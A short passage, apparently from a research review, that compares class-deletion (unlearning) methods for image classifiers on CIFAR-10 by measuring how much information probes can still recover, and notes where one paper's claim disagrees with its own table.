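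Gao and colleagues tied each class's last-layer weights to its average activations, so that a deletion method would have to change the features as well as the weights. In the best case on CIFAR-10, this reduced the probe's accuracy on the deleted class from 85.3% to 31.2%, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 92%. The last layer can therefore lose most of its evidence for a class with little effect on the others. The paper says that the tied versions consistently leave less information than retraining does, but in its own table two of the five methods left more on CIFAR-10, with probe accuracies of about 85%, compared with 77.4% for retraining. Nobody ran the probe on earlier layers, where a shared wheel detector would be.

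Cai and colleagues went further with a method called ERASE-M, which reduced the average accuracy of both kinds of probe to below 0.1%. It gives the activations of each deleted-class picture the same average and spread as those of a remaining class, so that the activations for a bus, for example, resemble those for a car or bird. However, it doesn't change the network, and it selects which pictures' activations to alter by checking whether the network classifies the pictures as the deleted class.
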